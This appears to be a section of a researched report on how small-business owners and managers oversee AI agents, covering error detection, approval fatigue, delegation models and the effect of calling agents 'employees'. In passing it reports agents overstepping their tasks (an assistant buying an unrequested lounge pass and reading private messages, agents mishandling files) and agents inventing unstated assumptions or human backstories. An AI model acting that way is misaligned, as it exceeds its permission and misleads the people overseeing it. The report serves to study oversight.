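The 50% detection rate is a guess, and the real rate could be much lower because human attention is limited. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Bainbridge's 1983 work on people who supervise automated systems. Bainbridge argued that as a machine takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is least prepared when they need to step in.

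People watching for rare signals also miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, a well-documented effect that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. At a 2% error rate, the owner would see an average of 49 correct actions for each wrong one.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice errors in an agent's work. They asked 36 people who knew at least the basics of the Python programming language to each complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check flagged in two, and had a defect but passed the check in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

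Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 recorded tasks that had one. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who had used AI agents more did no better. If the shop's owner were as good at spotting wrong payments as the beginners were at spotting defects, an hour spent checking the irreversible actions would prevent about $133 instead of $400.

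Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, because they tended to rate themselves as more thorough than usual on the tasks where they found the defect.

They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code, so five more minutes might not have revealed the other defects.

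An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the older findings on vigilance. Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Practice may explain part of that rise. The shop might wait months for feedback on a wrong tax code.

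**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are also more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. An owner who reads "refund: $400" and then looks up the order may be too quick to justify the amount. Working out the refund first would be a better check, but it takes longer.

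**Task switching** also takes time. The calculations above assume one uninterrupted hour, but approval requests arrive throughout the day, while the owner is serving customers or loading a van. Suppose each interruption adds two minutes for the owner to remember what the agent was doing and return to their own work. Checking each irreversible action would then take five minutes instead of three, so the owner could check only 12 of the 20 and would prevent $240 of losses. Answering the requests together at 4pm would avoid most interruptions, but urgent orders would have to wait.

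In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once using Magentic-UI, an agent that browsed the web and displayed its steps as text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium in Seattle. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong.

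Most often, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. This happened in six attempts, and three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

### Approval fatigue

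An approval step lets the owner stop a bad payment, but each request takes attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

People tended to approve requests without much scrutiny even before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 which found that people tend to accept consent notices that resemble familiar ones, and that few users pay attention to the permissions an app requests when they install it. With agents, the request may also lack the information needed to judge it. "Refund $400 for order 1182" looks fine unless the owner also sees that the customer was owed only $40.

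In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a person trusts an agent or has checked its work.

Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

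*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the shop owner's position. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

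The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven unrequested ones. They took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the shop's owner could check all 200 actions in 26 minutes.

But Yan's participants had an easier job than the owner. Each request described the action in plain language, and participants only had to decide whether it belonged to the task, without looking up an order or a tax code. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so there was less time between them for attention to fade, though participants might have been more careful if their own money had been at stake. They also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. At that rate, the owner would wrongly stop about 12 of the shop's 196 correct actions each day.

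People seemed more likely to approve an action if it looked harmless. In the same group, 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. People might approve a bookkeeping error that looks like ordinary work as easily as they approved the phone call.

Receiving fewer requests did not make people stricter. Yan also studied two groups in which software or the participants' own rules decided some of the actions. These participants answered 10 or 11 requests on average, compared with 18 in the group that was asked about every action. That group approved 40% of the unrequested actions it saw, while the group helped by software approved 46% and the group that set its own rules approved 67%. The 67% is harder to compare because those participants saw only the actions their rules referred to them. Still, cutting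 requests may save time without improving the decisions.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes everyday oversight, based on interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them every day. It identifies four forms of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts.

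| Form of oversight | What the developers did | A version for the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions and wrote standing instructions | List the actions that each agent must never take |
| Planning with the agent | Agreed on a plan and split the task into small pieces | Settle the products, prices and end date of a sale before any email goes out |
| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at the log, if they looked at all | Watch the purchasing agent place an unusual order |
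| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | Compare refunds with orders and the bank statement |

An hour spent on the first two forms could be worth more than an hour of checking. If clearer instructions cut the shop's error rate from 2% to 1.5%, the expected loss would fall by $218 a day. That is less than the $400 saved by checking the irreversible actions, but the saving would continue each day without another hour's work. It is uncertain whether an hour of rewriting would achieve that. Several developers felt they had little control over what an agent did, and one said agents sometimes followed instructions and sometimes strayed from them.

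Developers rarely monitored agents during a task. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so waiting for the result was easier. When they spotted a problem partway through, some found it more reliable to stop the agent and start again than to correct it.

Reviewing afterwards took more effort. Developers found it harder to understand code they had not written, and after an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to reread everything in case the fix had changed something else. The two-minute estimate for the shop does not include this second round of checking.

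The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed an agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, and skimmed for anything odd. When they lacked the knowledge to judge the work, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading each line and deciding it "looked legit". The owner would have much the same difficulty judging the bookkeeping agent's tax codes.

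Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. A match is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models often make the same mistakes. The shop also has no equivalent of a software test for most of its work. Comparing payments with the bank statement is close to one, but no program can check whether a reply to an angry customer was wise.

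The study does not show how much of this applies to small firms. Twelve of the developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the cost of running agents hardly affected their decisions. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for research in settings with fewer resources. They expect less experienced users to have the same problems more severely. That seems likely, although a shop owner checking a furniture order has knowledge that these developers lacked.

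### Showing the owner less, or something different

Part of the difficulty comes from how software presents an agent's work. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays with 12 participants, most of whom had taken part before. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

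Participants recognised the agent's wrong or unsupported answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the participants' comments point to a weakness of the flowchart. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one step badly.

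A list of the agent's assumptions could help the shop owner. The owner would see the risk of ordering the wrong leg from "assumed the customer has the current model of the table," but not from "looked up the part and placed the order."

In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record of the agent's steps and compared this new display with the original. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. They took 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, down from 271 with the original, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the higher confidence.

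The 54% is close to the rate assumed for the shop, but these participants needed nearly four minutes per answer. At that pace, the owner could check about 16 of the 20 irreversible actions in an hour and prevent about $346 of losses. The owner could well prevent less than that, since the participants worked at a technology company and half of the answers they saw were wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so it could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

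### When a sensible person stops checking

People can check AI work poorly even when they aren't tired or biased. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker who knows how good the AI is and weighs the trade-offs correctly may still decide not to check.

The worker chooses *d*, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort spent checking its output, both from 0 to 1. The chance that the task ends up right is

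(1 − d)p₁ + d·p₂ + d(1 − p₂)φ(s)p₁

where p₁ is the worker's success rate, p₂ is the AI's, and φ(s) is the chance that checking reveals an error. The three terms cover tasks that the worker does correctly by hand, tasks that the AI gets right, and tasks that the AI gets wrong but the worker catches and redoes correctly. The worker gains from each success, loses from each failure, and pays for the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work.

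For a given amount of checking, the overall value changes linearly with *d*, the share of work delegated, so if delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is better. The worker therefore does all the work by hand, delegates it all without checking, or delegates it all and checks.

A small difference in checking skill can change which of these options the worker chooses. The table uses Huang and colleagues' illustrative settings, in which the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success adds 8 to the payoff and a failure subtracts 6. Doing the task by hand subtracts 1, as does the most thorough check.

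| Choice | Value to a worker with checking skill 0.35 | Value to a worker with checking skill 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Delegate without checking | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Delegate and check | 3.49 | 3.52 |

One worker does everything by hand, while another, who is barely better at checking, delegates everything. The second worker catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 74.3%. This worker is still better off, because delegating saves effort.

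The shift from not checking to checking is more gradual. In the basic model, a worker who has already decided to delegate checks a little more as their skill improves. The shift becomes abrupt if the first few minutes of checking reveal almost nothing, as might happen when an owner has to learn how a tax rule works before judging any entries.

#### What this means for an owner

Under the model, an owner might sensibly check some departments and not others. They know furniture and customers, so checking the customer service agent's promises is worthwhile. If they can find only 5% of the bookkeeping agent's errors, checking its entries brings little benefit, and they may reasonably skip it. The books could then go unchecked without the owner being lazy or biased.

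The owner should then compare delegating without checking with the alternatives, such as doing the books by hand or paying a bookkeeper. In the table, a worker who is very poor at checking does best not to delegate. An owner who has no time to do the work may not have that option. When Huang and colleagues limited workers' time, some who would otherwise have done the work by hand delegated it without checking, and quality fell.

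In the model, access to AI cannot make a sole owner's firm worse off, because the owner shares the firm's interests and can always keep working by hand. An employee's interests can differ from the firm's, since an employee at the shop might save an hour by delegating supplier payments to an agent, while the shop bears most of the cost of a wrong payment.

The reassurance depends on the owner knowing how reliable the agent is. Suppose a worker who is poor at checking believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. With the same settings as before, delegating without checking appears to be worth 3.8, so the worker gives up manual work worth 3.5. Delegating is actually worth 3.1, so an error of five percentage points leaves the worker worse off than doing the work manually.

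The owner's calculation can also leave out harm to other people. A customer who receives the wrong table leg loses time, and the shop may never have to make up for it. Huang and colleagues note that the model covers a single moment and leaves out learning and the loss of skills. An owner who stops doing the books may gradually get worse at checking them.

Evidence for the model is limited. Huang and colleagues showed how to apply it using records from a study of clinicians reading chest X-rays, but they don't present this as a test of the model. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. The average time per case fell from 173 seconds to 117. This resembles the trade-off in the model, but a difference of two cases for one clinician could easily be due to chance.

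### Do better agents make heavy checking unnecessary?

Agents are improving quickly, so an owner might reasonably expect to check less each year. If the shop's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, the expected loss without any checking would drop from $872 a day to about $87. An hour spent checking the 20 irreversible actions would then prevent only $40 in losses. An owner who could earn more than that in an hour of selling furniture would be right to stop checking every one of them.

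This is a strong reason to choose reliable agents and to drop checks that are no longer worth doing. But the savings depend on the agents' work staying the same. A shop whose agents rarely make mistakes will probably let them place larger orders and handle more payments. If the error rate fell to a tenth of its current level and the shop let its agents take ten times as many irreversible actions, the expected loss from those actions would still be $800 a day.

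The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, because they would be rarer and a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtler. With an error rate of 0.2%, the owner would check the irreversible actions for 25 working days, on average, before coming across an error, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

Progress is also uneven across departments. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well at software partly because programs can test the results and errors show up quickly. Agents struggle most where a qualified person has to judge the work, as in law, or where nobody can tell whether a long-range plan was the best one. They may therefore improve more slowly at the shop's tax questions and stock planning than their impressive programming results suggest. Reid and colleagues add that in many settings, an agent's consistency at a task matters more than whether it can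 do the task at all.

Better AI could also lead some people to check too little. In Huang and colleagues' model, when the AI's true success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who is quick at the task but poor at checking switches from doing it by hand, with a 75% success rate, to delegating it without checking. The worker gains, but the value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2 with the paper's settings. A sole owner who judged the AI correctly would not have this problem, because the saved effort would be their own.

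Two agents with almost the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Those systems made far more errors than the shop's agents do in this example, so the percentages don't transfer directly. But if the owner had to review the same shares of the shop's 200 daily actions at two minutes each, it would take about 157 minutes a day with the first system and 118 with the second.

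## How do owners come to trust agents, and do job titles change how they check?

An owner who has watched an agent answer customers well for a month will probably check it less the next month. That can be sensible, because a dependable agent needs less checking than an erratic one. Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a system about as much as its reliability at the task warrants. Problems start when trust comes from something other than that reliability, such as good work in another department, a convincing plan or a job title.

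### How trust forms

Each correct answer from a single-purpose tool, such as a postage calculator, is evidence that the next one will be correct. An AI agent does many kinds of work and is better at some than at others. Suppose the furniture shop's owner reads 20 good product descriptions and decides that the same agent can handle sales tax. The descriptions are some evidence that it can, because the same model would do both jobs, but 20 correct tax entries would be much stronger evidence. A careful owner would check each new kind of task almost as closely as if the agent were new.

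This mistake is easy to make because human skills tend to go together. A bookkeeper who can explain an invoice clearly has probably learned some accounting. A language model can write clearly about almost anything, so a clear explanation is weak evidence that it chose the right tax code.

Owners can also change their minds too slowly after an error. Suppose the owner thinks the bookkeeping agent gets either 1% or 5% of entries wrong, and considers the two equally likely. They check 30 entries and find no mistakes. The odds that this is the better agent are now

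(0.99 / 0.95)³⁰ ≈ 3.4 to 1

which is a probability of about 78%. Then the next entry is wrong. An error is five times as likely from the worse agent, so the odds fall to about 0.7 to 1, or 41%. The agent would need 39 more correct entries in a row to get back to 78%.

An owner who dismisses the error as a one-off is therefore giving it too little weight, unless they have found and fixed the cause. Any extra alertness after an error may not last, as the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggested.

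The calculation assumes that the owner recognises every error. If they recognise only half, 30 entries that look right raise the probability of having the better agent to just 65%. An owner who counts them as 30 correct entries will trust the agent too much. This overtrust is worst in the departments the owner knows least about. If the bookkeeping and customer service agents make the same number of mistakes, the owner will notice more of the customer service agent's and may conclude that the bookkeeping agent is more reliable.

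Plausible plans can hide mistakes in a similar way. A plan to check the stock, order timber for 80 tables and book a delivery looks reasonable at every step, but the agent may have got the 80 from an old spreadsheet. Some participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked sound. A good plan is evidence that the agent understood the job, but the owner has to look at the results to find out whether it used the right numbers and carried out each step properly.

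### Why founders with similar beliefs delegate differently

An owner with an accurate view of an agent still has to decide whether to give it the work. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied this decision in *Delegating to AI* (2026), a Harvard Business School working paper summarised in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*. They surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups, which had an average of 16 employees.

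The founders estimated how often AI could handle customer service inquiries as well as a skilled person. They then rated how likely they were to give the work to a person alone, a person working with AI, or AI alone. The average ratings were 42.2%, 74.2% and 39.3%. (Founders rated each option separately, so the figures don't add up to 100%.)

Founders who rated AI's performance higher were more willing to delegate to it, but their ratings explained only part of the variation in willingness. Founders who thought AI matched a skilled person on about half of inquiries still differed sharply in how willing they were to let it work alone.

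Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly assigned founders to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI in customer service. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. Changing founders' beliefs seems to affect their choices, but most of the differences between founders remained.

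Those differences may reflect how much mistakes cost each firm rather than poor judgement. Suppose an agent answers 90% of inquiries correctly and a person would charge $4 to answer each one without mistakes. If a wrong answer costs a firm $5, the agent's errors cost an average of $0.50 per inquiry. If a wrong answer costs $200, because each customer is a hotel chain ordering furniture for 60 rooms, the average is $20. Two owners could agree on how accurate the agent is, and the first would be right to use it while the second would be right to pay the person.

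The founders also disagreed about how much AI had helped them. Those using generative AI estimated that they would need, on average, 55% more employees to produce the same work without it, but the median was 17% and the most common answer was zero. Founders who had deliberately built AI into their workflows gave an average of 91.4%, compared with 24% where employees used it informally. These are guesses about a situation the founders have not observed, and firms that build AI into their workflows may differ in other ways.

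Founders who had formally integrated AI were also more likely to say it had let them avoid or postpone hiring. That saves money, but it may leave the firm with fewer people to notice an agent's mistakes.

At 16 employees, these firms are close to the furniture shop in size, but their founders are much more familiar with the technology, and 66% of the firms sell a product or service that includes generative AI. The study also recorded what founders said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a real customer is waiting.

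### An experiment on job titles

A role label is a human-style name, job title or place on the organisation chart given to an agent. Products that present agents as departments rely on these labels. An owner might unconsciously expect an agent called "finance lead" to have a finance lead's training. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether labels affect checking. Wiles is at Boston University, and the other three researchers work for the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy.

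Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports on a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance from the United States, Canada and the European Union. In the survey, 31% of respondents said their organisation's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) gives two examples: an entry-level job that required more than ten years' experience, and a claim in a budget that a contract would cut costs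 when the spreadsheet showed costs rising.

Every manager in a given field saw the same documents. Only the description of who had drafted them varied, and the researchers assigned it at random:

- **AI tool:** The manager had used an AI tool, which they had recently started using for this kind of work.
- **AI employee:** The drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee that had joined the manager's team six months earlier, reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
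- **Human employee:** The drafts came from "Alex", a person with the same place on the chart and the same six months on the team.

#### The average result

Across all 813 managers, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. The measure of review quality was an accuracy score called F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of the reviewer's flags that mark real errors:

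F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

If a document set has 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which are real errors, precision is 0.7 and the detection rate is 0.35. F1 is about 0.47, compared with 1 for a perfect review.

Managers scored an average of 0.481 when the work they reviewed was labeled as an AI tool's. The average was 0.003 lower with the AI employee label and 0.001 lower with the human label. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI employee and AI tool labels runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. Managers found only about 41% of the errors whichever label they saw, which is a bigger concern for an owner than any difference between the labels.

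#### Managers whose firms already list agents on charts

The results were different at organisations that already had AI agents on their charts. The table shows how the results there changed when AI was labelled an employee rather than a tool. The last column shows how much that change differed from the change among managers at other organisations.

| Outcome | With the AI tool label | Change with the AI employee label | Difference from other managers (95% interval) |
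|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.44 | −0.07 | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.01) |
| Detection rate | 37% | −7 points | −9 points (−16 to −1) |
| Asked for another reviewer when the request carried a risk | 50% | +22 points | +25 points (+8 to +42) |
| Responsibility the manager accepted | 51% | −9 points | −10 points (−20 to 0) |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | +7 points (−1 to +14) |

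The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the March 2026 draft paper. Judging by them, the result for extra review is the most certain, and the true effect on accuracy could be very small. The intervals for responsibility include zero, so the evidence that the label shifts blame from the manager to the AI is weaker than the headlines suggest.

The draft doesn't state how many managers were in this group. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such organisations, there were about 187, or roughly 62 per label. Only 713 managers submitted their reviewed documents, so the accuracy results would be based on about 55 per label.

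#### Why some reports say 16% and others 18%

The draft's 16% figure is the relative fall in the accuracy score, which dropped by 0.069 from 0.44. The draft's abstract calls this a reduction in "error catching", but the score also reflects false alarms. The detection rate fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, a relative fall of about 19%.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice about the researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, instead reports that 18% fewer errors were found, without explaining the calculation. The 18% is probably a slightly different estimate of the fall in the detection rate, but it could come from another version of the analysis. A revision of the paper appeared in July under the subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* still gives the paper's result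 as about 16%.

A bigger problem is that many reports leave out who the figure applies to. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, says only that people caught 18% fewer errors. State of Brand correctly limits the figure to managers whose organisations list agents on charts. A reader of O'Donnell's version might conclude that naming an agent makes anyone careless, when the average effect was close to zero.

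#### How strong is the evidence?

Looking for effects in subgroups after finding none overall can produce false positives. The draft splits the managers by whether their organisation puts agents on its organisation chart, how often they use AI, whether they work in technology, and firm size. Even if labels had no effect on anyone, four independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95⁴).

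A public plan made in advance would help settle this. The study's trial registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, so readers can't check whether it includes the subgroup.

Wiles and colleagues have a reason to expect the pattern. A manager whose own organisation treats agents as staff can take "AI employee" seriously, while other managers may see it as an empty phrase. The results for accuracy, extra review and responsibility also fit that explanation, but they come from the same people, so they don't confirm it independently. None of the other three ways of dividing the managers produced the same pattern.

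However, the organisations were not chosen at random. Those with agents on their charts were more likely to be very large, and their managers were more likely to use generative AI every week. The draft tests such differences one at a time, so a combination of them could still explain part of the result.

The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Someone might reasonably check an assistant less after six months of apparently good work. The human Alex had been there just as long and didn't get a less careful review, which counts against this explanation, but people may draw different conclusions from six months with a machine. Because the experiment varied name, job, reporting line and length of service together, it can't show which of them matters.

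### Less checking without more trust

The results don't fit well with the explanation that managers checked ALEX-3's work less because they trusted it more. The label produced no detectable increase in managers' confidence when they signed off the documents. Managers at the organisations with charted agents also asked for another reviewer more often, which they would have little reason to do if they trusted the document.

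Wiles suggests that the managers felt less responsible. She told HCAMag that if you call a spreadsheet Steve, you might eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), she speculates that managers could blame an error on the technology team or on the executives who wanted AI employees. One manager interviewed for the paper said of the AI's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

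Many of the extra requests seem to have been wise, judging by the experiment's own measure. Yet Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describes them as people "passing the buck" and creating work for someone else (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*), and State of Brand calls them unnecessary.

When asking for another reviewer carried no penalty, nearly everyone did so. The researchers then changed the rules so that managers who asked gained three tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. Asking therefore made sense for anyone who thought they had probably missed most of the errors. At organisations with agents on their charts, the AI employee label raised the share of managers who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points. These managers found only about 30% of the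 errors on average, so a second reviewer would usually have had many left to find.

This pattern is harmful if the second person to review the documents also assumes that someone else is responsible, because the firm then pays for two reviews and benefits from neither. But if that person reviews them carefully, the firm may catch more errors than it would have with one slightly more diligent manager.

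A person can also check less because checking finds too little to be worth the effort, not because they misplace blame. In the model by Huang and colleagues, some people sensibly delegate work without checking it for this reason. A manager who expects a colleague to review the same budget gains even less from a thorough first check. The experiment can't separate this calculation from a weaker sense of responsibility.

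Managers' accounts of how carefully they review AI work are a poor guide to their accuracy. Where agents appear on the organisation chart, 66% of managers said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere. Yet in the experiment, managers from those organisations were no more accurate than the others at reviewing the AI tool's work.

### Would the furniture shop's owner react in the same way?

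Only 9% of the managers surveyed worked at firms with up to 50 employees, like the furniture shop. Smaller firms were also less likely to have agents on their charts. The draft's figures imply that about 15% of managers at firms with at most 200 employees, the smallest group, had agents on their charts, compared with about 35% at firms with more than 10,000. At those rates, the experiment would have included fewer than 30 such managers from the smallest group, or about nine for each label, which is far too few to show whether the main result holds for that group.

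The draft compares firms with more than 1,000 employees with smaller ones. At the smaller firms, the AI employee label had almost no effect on accuracy (+0.005) or requests for another reviewer, but it raised the share of responsibility that managers assigned to the AI by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 9). Managers there seem to have blamed the AI more without checking its work less carefully. Most of these firms would still be much larger than the furniture shop, but the result suggests that a shift in blame doesn't always lead to worse checking.

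Wiles suggests to HCAMag that managers at a large company may assume someone competent chose ALEX-3 for them. The shop's owner, however, chose the agents, pays for their mistakes and can't blame an executive who insisted on them. This should weaken the effect, though an owner who rents a ready-made team might assume that the vendor has tested it.

The effect could be stronger among the shop's other five staff. For example, an employee packing orders from the purchasing agent's list might see a child's chair on an order whose customer note mentions a grandmother's eightieth birthday. If a colleague had written the list, the employee might ask them about the mismatch, but with an agent called "Purchasing Manager", they might assume that the decision belongs to the agent or the owner. Nobody seems to have tested this in a small firm.

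An owner who has doubts can't pass the work up to a boss. The nearest equivalents are an outside accountant, who charges for the time, and another AI agent, which is cheap but may be too lenient. The Star mentions a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that several language models preferred text written by AI to text written by humans. If the same preference affects reviews of business documents, a second agent could be a poor substitute for a human reviewer. The managers who found fewer errors asked for another reviewer more often, and that person might have found some of the errors they missed. An owner who checks less and has nobody to ask has no second reviewer to catch missed errors.

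The managers also reviewed finished documents from a single assistant. At the shop, five agents pass work to one another, and some take irreversible actions. A label might matter more in a team, because calling one agent "CEO" or "manager" could lead the owner to believe that it has reviewed the others' work. It might matter less, because the owner would soon see the agents as parts of one piece of software. The experiment offers no evidence either way.

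Even if the effect carried over in full, the choice of which actions to check would matter more. In the earlier example, errors in the shop's 20 irreversible actions cost an expected $800 a day. An hour spent checking those actions would prevent $296 of losses at a detection rate of 37%, but about $239 at 30%, so a badly chosen label would cost the owner $57 a day. Spending the hour on 30 random actions instead would prevent only about $48 of losses, even at the higher detection rate.

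### Other evidence on AI teammates

Supporters of role labels often hope that they will make staff more comfortable with AI, and the experiment by Wiles and colleagues offers some support for this. With the AI tool label, 58% of managers said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and the share was about 11 percentage points higher with the AI employee label. This effect appeared across the whole sample.

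Comfort didn't make managers more eager to use AI, however. About 89% already wanted to adopt AI tools, and calling the AI an employee made no detectable difference to that share. It also made no significant difference to the share who would give such an assistant at least some authority to decide on its own. The human employee label did raise that share, by 23 points from about 43%.

The March draft's experiment found no effect of the AI employee label on job worries, although some reports claim the label increased them. Rogelberg says concern rose 7% and trust fell 10% among managers who saw the label. In the draft, these links come from the survey, where managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate were more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how the organisation would use AI, but also more optimistic and keener to adopt it. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior*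 (2026) similarly links a 13% rise in uncertainty about professional identity to how leaders talk about AI. Leaders who call AI a teammate may also be the ones planning to cut jobs, so the label may not be causing the worry.

Other research on blame points in nearly the opposite direction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that pairing an employee with AI can lead people to hold the employee more responsible, even when this is unwarranted. It covers morally sensitive decisions such as lending, hiring and compliance, and attributes the effect to people's belief that the human has more autonomy than the AI.

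The two findings may be compatible. Wiles and colleagues asked reviewers who was accountable for documents someone else had drafted, and the reviewers still assigned most of the responsibility to themselves. The AIHR research is about how people judge a human who works alongside AI when the outcome is harmful or disputed. If both effects applied at the furniture shop, the owner could feel less responsible for a rude email from the customer service agent while the customer held the owner fully responsible.

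People who think of AI as a tool describe habits that favour checking. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers who called AI a tool said they treated its output as provisional, limited the tasks they gave it and made clear who owned the final decision. One software engineer said, "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine." The interviews can't show that the word "tool" produced these habits, because people who want to keep control may simply prefer the word.

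Research on working with AI is also sometimes less relevant to labels than it looks. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which generative AI changed both performance and how expertise and social connection work within teams. The experiment tests the effects of having AI to work with, which a firm could get without calling the AI a teammate or giving it a name.

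Labels may also affect the agent, since a job title or personal history in its instructions is part of the model's input. For example, the HurumoAI agents invented human pasts to go with their human names. But Pitre and colleagues found that giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often their discussions failed. A persona is therefore not a dependable way to make an agent better at its job, and a detailed one gives the agent more to make things up about.

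### Labels as a way to mark scope

Firms still have good reason to give each agent a defined job. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that firms should bring in an agent much as they would a new member of staff, not as they would install software. Each agent would have a set job, limits on what it may do, clear lines of accountability and periodic reviews, while humans would remain responsible for oversight and risk. He expects this to help leaders divide work between people and machines, and to make staff more willing to accept agents.

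At the furniture shop, a written job description would make an agent's unexpected actions easier to notice and give the owner a standard for evaluating the agent. A monthly evaluation would show whether the agent still deserves the trust it earned at the start.

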